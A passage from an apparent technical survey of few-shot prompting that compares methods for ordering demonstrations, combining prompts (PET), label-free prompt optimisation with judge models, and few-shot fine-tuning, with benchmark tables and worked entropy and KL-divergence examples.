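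The gap of 5 to 7 points may be slightly too large. The "best" wording seems to have been chosen by its score on the same 120 test questions used to measure the gap for each kind of fact, so part of its lead would be luck. This doesn't affect the comparison with random choice, which is the more worrying result for someone with five examples.

### Using several prompts at once

In a reply, Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, accepted that these rules can't reliably find the best prompt, but argued that users don't need to find it. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), uses several:

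1. The user writes a few prompt formats for the task.
2. For each format, the method fine-tunes a separate copy of a language model on the labelled examples.
3. The copies label a set of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier learns from their combined answers.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts" compared 23 prompt formats on news articles, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions, with 10 or 100 labelled examples. PET, which combines several formats, was more accurate than the best single format. Four formats did nearly as well as all 23, and adding formats made of random words hardly lowered accuracy, even when they outnumbered the real ones.

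They then turned to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no labelled development set. The test labels are private, so nobody can tune a prompt on them. The figures are macro-F1 scores for four of the tasks and the average across all 11.

| Task | Prompted GPT-3 | PET | Non-expert humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of adverse drug effects | 68.6 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
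| Banking questions, 77 categories | 29.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| Overruling (a legal task) | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Hateful tweets | 52.6 | 48.3 | 72.2 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 62.7 | 69.6 | 73.5 |

Schick and Schütze count PET's performance as close to human on seven of the 11 tasks. The result on one of the seven means little, because the human annotators did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

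The result shows that 50 examples can produce a good classifier without tuning any settings on the task itself. It is only weak evidence about choosing a prompt for a frozen model, because PET changes the weights. PET also trained on the unlabelled test inputs, which RAFT's rules allow. Its settings came from the experiments on news, reviews and questions, which had plenty of labels. Perez and colleagues put methods designed on other datasets in a separate category, so by their definition PET's RAFT score is not quite a true few-shot result either.

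### Testing orders on text that the model writes

Lu and colleagues kept the model frozen and looked for a good order of the demonstrations without any extra labels. Spotting an order that makes the model give one label to nearly everything requires only some texts to classify, and the model can write those itself. With four demonstrations, the method works as follows:

1. Write out all 24 orders of the demonstrations.
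2. After each order, let the model continue the prompt, so that it writes a new example in the same format.
3. Throw away the labels it wrote, which may be wrong, and pool the texts.
4. Use each order as a prompt to classify every text in the pool.
5. Give each order an entropy score and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. For the global score, s(label) is the share of the texts that receive each label:

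global entropy = − sum over labels of s(label) × ln s(label)

Suppose that with one order of examples, the model labels nine of ten texts "Positive" and one "Negative". The global entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With another order, the model labels five texts each way, so the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for two labels. The method ranks the second order higher.

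Local entropy uses the probabilities behind each answer:

local entropy = average over texts of − sum over labels of p(label | text, prompt) × ln p(label | text, prompt)

It is high when the model is unsure. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a model that is very confident about every text is probably not working properly. The two scores can disagree, as in this invented case with ten texts.

| Order | Probability of "Positive" | Global entropy | Local entropy |
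|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 for five texts, 0.01 for the other five | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.55 for all ten | 0 | 0.69 |

Global entropy prefers order A, which separates the texts sharply. Local entropy prefers order B, which is useless.

Global entropy raised accuracy over the average of all the orders by a mean of 13% across eleven tasks, and local entropy raised it by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so a 13% gain would take an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. The table shows a few cases, and its last column gives the accuracy of the four orders that did best on the real labels.

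| Model and task | All orders | Local entropy | Global entropy | Best four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, SST-2 | 66.8 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion, SST-2 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, SST-2 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, Subj | 71.2 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, SST-5 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 58.2 |

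The gains were mostly in the smaller models. Global entropy raised the GPT-2 model's average over the eleven tasks from 61.8% to 69.4%, but the largest GPT-3 model's only from 80.6% to 81.7%.

Lu and colleagues also tried using two of the four labelled examples as demonstrations and the other two as a development set. On SST-2 with the largest GPT-2, this reached 71.4%, slightly better than an average order and 10 points worse than choosing the order by global entropy. This agrees with the finding that a handful of labels is a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

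The method assumes that a good prompt spreads its answers evenly across the labels. If nine out of ten texts are positive, an order that labels all of them correctly has a global entropy of 0.33 and ranks below an order that wrongly labels four of the positive texts negative. The score depends on the mixture of texts that the model writes, which may differ from the real mixture. Global entropy can also reward random guessing, since guesses are evenly spread. On CB, where one of the three classes makes up about half of the examples, the method still raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.9%, so unequal classes do not always make it fail.

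### Matching the expected share of each label

Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, made the assumption about class sizes explicit. They score an order by the distance between two sets of label shares, the shares that the model produces, P, and the shares it ought to produce, Q. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

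distance = sum over labels of P(label) × ln(P(label) / Q(label))

P and Q depend on what data the user has. With only the demonstrations, P is the model's output for an empty query and Q is an even split across the classes. Contextual calibration uses the same measurement, but to correct the model's predictions rather than to choose an order. If the user also has unlabelled texts, P is the average of the model's class probabilities over them. If the user knows how common each class is, those proportions replace the even split.

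Take again a company whose messages are 80% normal and 20% urgent. The average probabilities under the two orders are invented.

| Order | Average for normal / urgent | Distance from an even split | Distance from 80 / 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.223 |

Without the true proportions, the method would choose order B. With them, it chooses order A.

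Xu and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets and nine models of up to 13 billion weights. In one set of results, average accuracy was 71.2% with the demonstrations alone, 73.1% with 256 unlabelled texts, and 74.0% when the method also knew the class proportions. With the demonstrations alone, the method sometimes did no better than random orders. On the 13-billion-weight LLaMA with corrected scores, it reached 72.0%, against 72.2% for random orders. The class proportions came from the labels of the same 256 texts. A real user would not have those labels and would need an outside estimate, such as how common a disease is among a clinic's patients.

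### Searching with labelled examples

A user who has a few hundred labels can test many orders. Li and colleagues drew 128 random orders, measured each on a development set of up to 1,000 labelled examples, and kept the best one. They compared it with the order that performed best on the test set.

For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy. Tasks in which the model writes out an answer needed 64 to 100 orders to recover 95%. In both cases, results stopped improving at about 250 labelled examples.

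These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If the best order gives 85% accuracy and an average one gives 80%, a user who picks at random already gets, on average, 94% of the best accuracy. The method also needs 250 labels, roughly 9 to 30 times as many as the 8 to 28 demonstrations in the classification prompts, so it belongs in the tuned few-shot setting.

Good orders did not carry over from one dataset to another. The best order for the GSM8K mathematics problems did no better than an average order on the MATH problems, and the best order for MATH did no better than average on GSM8K. This is not very surprising, because an order in these tests is a rule for rearranging an alphabetical list, and there is no reason to expect the fifth problem in one list to resemble the fifth in another.

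Testing random orders becomes inefficient as prompts grow, since even eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) replaces the random draws with a learned probability distribution that favours orders that work. The method gives each demonstration a weight and fills the positions one by one, choosing among the remaining demonstrations in proportion to their weights. If demonstrations A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7, and B then comes second with probability 2/3. The order A, B, C therefore has about a 38% chance of being drawn, compared with 17% if the weights were equal.

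PLR starts with equal weights, draws a batch of orders and tests each on labelled training data. It keeps the best fifth, adjusts the weights to make those orders more probable, and repeats. Finally, it draws several orders and uses a separate labelled set to pick one. One version mixes four distributions, each with its own weights, because a single set of weights can't express a preference such as "B second, but only if A is first".

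The table gives average accuracy on five classification tasks with 16 demonstrations. Random search tested as many orders as PLR did.

| Method | Extra information | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Global entropy | None | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Label distribution | Unlabelled texts, class proportions | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Random search | Labelled examples | 74.7 | 77.0 |
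| PLR, four distributions | Labelled examples | 76.5 | 78.7 |

PLR's lead over random search is just under 2 points. The lead was larger on GSM8K with four demonstrations, where PLR reached 40.9% and random search reached 36.1%. But four demonstrations have only 24 possible orders, so a better search method is unlikely to explain that gap. Luck or PLR's additional labelled training data is a more likely explanation.

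Batorski and Swoboda may not have tested the original global entropy method. They describe it as favouring orders that make the model consistently confident, while Lu and colleagues favour orders whose answers are evenly spread. If the code follows Batorski and Swoboda's description, the table does not show that the original method is almost useless on newer models.

### Letting a model write the instructions

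The order of the examples is only one part of a prompt. Automatic prompt optimisation uses a language model to rewrite the instructions, test the new versions and keep the better ones. Most of these methods need labels to test the prompts. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with a model's judgements.

The method starts with a pool of candidate instructions, 20 in the main experiment. A model answers the same question under two instructions at a time, and a judge model picks the better response. If the answers differ, the judge decides which one is right, and if they agree, it compares the reasoning. An instruction's score is the number of other instructions it beats more than half the time. Testing every pair thoroughly would take too many comparisons, so the method concentrates on promising instructions whose comparisons are still undecided.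 It also drops weak instructions now and then and adds reworded versions of the best one so far.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 reasoning tasks, using Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) for writing, judging and answering. Their method was the most accurate label-free method on 13 of them. On Web of Lies, where the model must decide whether a person in a chain of claims is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 76.6% without an added instruction to 94.2%. On a logic puzzle with seven objects, it fell from 73.9% to 71.1%.

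The method's results depend on how accurate the judge is. When two answers differed, Llama 3.3 picked the right one 85% of the time on Web of Lies but only 59% on a task about geometric shapes, where chance is 50%. On the shapes task, the method lost to an earlier label-free optimiser from *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to work with as few as three sample questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which was right 87% of the time, the method took the lead. So labels are unnecessary only when some available model can already recognise a correct answer. Using a strong, expensive model as the judge can still make sense if a cheaper one will do the daily work.

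Optimisers that use labels can bring large gains. *GEPA* (2025), in which a model reflects in writing on its trial runs, reports beating a leading rival by more than 10%. But *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) found no benefit from a simpler optimiser on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Given 100 to 300 labelled examples for each of six tasks, the optimiser averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, against 74.5% for the starting instruction. Putting the same examples into the prompt as demonstrations gave 76.9% to 77.8%. The difference between the top two configurations was not statistically significant on any task, so the safest conclusion is that labelling examples for the optimiser was not worthwhile here.

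Optimising a prompt can also make a model worse at requirements that aren't scored. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers, including GEPA, on questions that required an answer with valid citations in a fixed format. Correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, while valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. The new prompts made the model reason at length first, so many responses hit the 200-token limit before reaching the answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed nearly all of the damage. Like good example orders, optimised prompts often fail to transfer to another benchmark or model (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026).

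### Fine-tuning on the few examples

Someone with a few dozen labelled examples could also use them to fine-tune the model. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) found in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* that this makes the wording of the prompt matter much less. They fine-tuned two small models, of 223 million and 330 million weights, on 16 examples per class, and used another 16 per class to decide when to stop training. Some of their prompts were null prompts, which contain only the input and a blank for the label word.

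The table gives results for the larger model. Fine-tuning here updates only the bias terms, constants that the network adds at each layer, which make up about 0.1% of the weights. CB is scored by F1 and the other tasks by accuracy.

| Task | Frozen model with demonstrations | Fine-tuned, written prompt | Fine-tuned, null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 49.2 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| CB | 51.2 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
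| RTE | 60.7 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 89.6 |

Null prompts did about as well as written ones on these tasks, but wording still mattered when Logan and colleagues updated all of the weights. In that setting, the null prompt scored 83.8% on SST-2 and the written one scored 92.6%. The in-context learning results in the first column are also a weak baseline, because the method works best in models hundreds of times larger.

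Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They started from T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, and trained a small set of added numbers that rescale its internal signals. They used one fixed training recipe for every task. On nine datasets, their method averaged 72.4%, against 66.6% for the largest GPT-3 with demonstrations in its prompt. On RAFT, it scored 75.8%, above GPT-3's 62.7% and the human baseline of 73.5%.

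Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2. Each answer then needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's computation, because the model was much smaller and did not have to process the demonstrations again for every query. Liu and colleagues had developed their recipe on other labelled datasets, as Schick and Schütze had with PET. The person with the new task needs no examples beyond the 50, but does need a model whose weights can be changed, which rules out GPT-6 Astra.
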